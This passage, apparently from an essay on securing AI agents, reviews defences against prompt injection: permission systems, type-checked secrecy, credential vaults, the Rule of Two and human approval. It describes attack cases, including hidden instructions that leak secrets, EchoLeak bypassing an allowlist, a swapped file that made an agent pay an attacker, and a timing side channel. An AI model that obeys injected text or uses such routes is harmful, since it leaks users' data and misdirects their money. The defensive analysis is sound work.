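Most of these tests also used fixed attacks, which had made earlier defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to Progent, a defence in which a model writes permissions for each task and ordinary code enforces them. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But this was a single handwritten attack, tested on a small model. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

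### Secrecy that a compiler checks

CaMeL and FIDES check labels while the agent is working. A compiler can check a program before it runs, including the branches it will skip, which is where CaMeL missed a leak. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system built on this principle, in which the agent writes programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly.

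In Scala, a type describes what kind of value something is. TACIT uses an extension of Scala in which a function's type also lists its capabilities, such as access to a file or the network. Secret text arrives in a wrapper, and the agent may apply a function to it only if the function has no capabilities. A function that counts the words in a secret contract passes the check. One that also saves the text to an ordinary file doesn't compile, so it never runs. The result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the text, but the agent sees only asterisks.

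The researchers ran 131 trials on each of two models, using hidden instructions, direct requests for secrets, and false claims of authority. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

The models could still work well in this form. Compared with ordinary tool calls, they scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on customer-service tasks, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of problems on a coding test, down from 43.3%.

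The guarantee covers only data that someone has marked as secret. It stops applying when the agent starts an outside program, and it doesn't cover timing, so an agent could reveal one bit by working longer when the answer is yes.

### Keeping passwords out of the context window

Agents need API keys and similar credentials to use other services. If a user pastes a key into the chat, copies may end up in logs, saved memories and generated code. A credential vault avoids this because the agent names the service it needs, and software outside the model adds the key to the request.

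Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested such a vault in September. They work for Corvic AI, which makes it. An agent's program logged in to GitHub without ever holding the key. The researchers then looked for credentials in the program's settings, in 12 common file locations and in requests to unrelated websites, and found none. All 16 checks had the expected result. One connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the key didn't leak.

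Sixteen checks chosen by the vendor show that an agent can use a key it can't read, but they can't establish how often such a vault fails. The vault prevents an attacker from stealing the key through the agent, but a hijacked agent can still use it. If the key permits deletion, for example, the vault will add the key to the hijacked agent's delete request. The researchers themselves judged that the vault barely reduces the risk from excessive permissions.

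### Simpler rules

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that needs no labels. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

The last property is broader than its counterpart in the lethal trifecta, which covers only communication, so the rule also applies to an agent that could delete an order. But Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads a supplier's files and private revenue data but can't send anything can still give its own user a false total. Memory also makes it harder to define a "session", because an agent that loads notes it saved from an outside email last week is processing untrustworthy input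 today.

A limit on outgoing traffic lets an agent contact only addresses on an approved list. EchoLeak got past such a list through an approved service, so the shop has to consider what strangers could use each approved service to do. Kenney and colleagues also recommend preventing redirects from sending keys or sensitive results elsewhere.

Human approval can stop any action if the person notices what is wrong. Willison warns that people who face constant requests start to approve everything, and recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. A request that shows only the proposed action doesn't help much either, because sending a replacement laptop for a real order looks legitimate. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing the labels and the data's origin, so the employee would see that the damage report came from an outsider's note.

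The defences cover the four harms unevenly:

| Defence | Exfiltration | Inference | Poisoning | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | blocks direct leaks | partial | blocks resulting actions, not false answers | blocks those with an untrusted origin |
| Type-checked secrecy | blocks leaks of marked data | partial | no | only where the agent lacks the capability |
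| Credential vault | keys only | no | no | no |
| Permissions that fall | blocks sending after untrusted reading | no | blocks resulting actions, not false answers | yes, after untrusted reading |
| Rule of Two | yes, if one property is missing | no | no | yes, if the agent can't act |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | partial | no | no | only actions on outside services |
| Human approval | if the person notices | no | if the person notices | if the person notices |

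Inference is the biggest gap in these rules. Under strict labels, an analyst who may not read individual tax records can't receive a national total either, because it derives from all of them, unless someone relabels the total as public. Once two totals are public, the labels don't prevent the analyst from subtracting one from the other to infer individual data, so the shop or tax office would still need a defence such as differential privacy.

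Permissions and data-flow rules also don't prevent false answers. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that only change text. A system could at least label answers based on outside text as untrusted.

### Use in products

Information-flow control began to reach commercial developers in 2026. On May 20, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. The framework gives every piece of content an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and carries them through tool calls. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental, so its release is weak evidence that companies rely on it.

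Simpler rules are more common. According to Microsoft, most agents in use at the time of the announcement relied on a warning in the system prompt or a manually written list of permitted items. GitHub's Copilot Chat lets its agent read without asking but requires approval for other tool calls. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, tells security teams that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

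### Tasks that need every capability

The main objection to these rules is that a useful agent needs private data, outside text and the power to act, so keeping them apart may leave little worth automating. The developers of TypeGuard, another type-checking system, found that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" (quoted by Garby and colleagues).

The AgentDojo benchmark gives a rough idea of how many tasks this affects. Costa and colleagues classified its 97 tasks by whether the agent has to read the data before it can choose its next step. It does in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks, or 20 tasks in total. The objection is therefore strong for about a fifth of the benchmark. Agents also fail many of the other tasks, but largely because models handle hidden data poorly, and stronger models already do better.

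One reply is that some tasks don't suit an unattended agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who accept this limit. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

The two successful attacks on Randori support that reply. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori lets its planning model mark data as trusted, and the model had marked the file that way. Without that ability, Randori blocked the attack but would also have blocked a genuine bill. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a fake one here, because the user has let whoever wrote the file decide where the money goes. A human clerk with the same instructions would also have paid the attacker.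 Companies guard against this by checking invoices against purchase orders, and an agent could do the same, taking the payee and the amount from the company's own records.

I find this reply convincing for payments, deletions and private records, where one mistake can do serious harm, but less so for small, reversible actions. If a company won't let an agent add a meeting to a calendar because the invitation came by email, it loses a lot of convenience to prevent a minor nuisance. For such actions, a model that strongly resists injection, combined with an undo button, may be enough. The order agent could reasonably move a delivery to another day because of a courier's note, but a refund based on the same note should wait for an employee.
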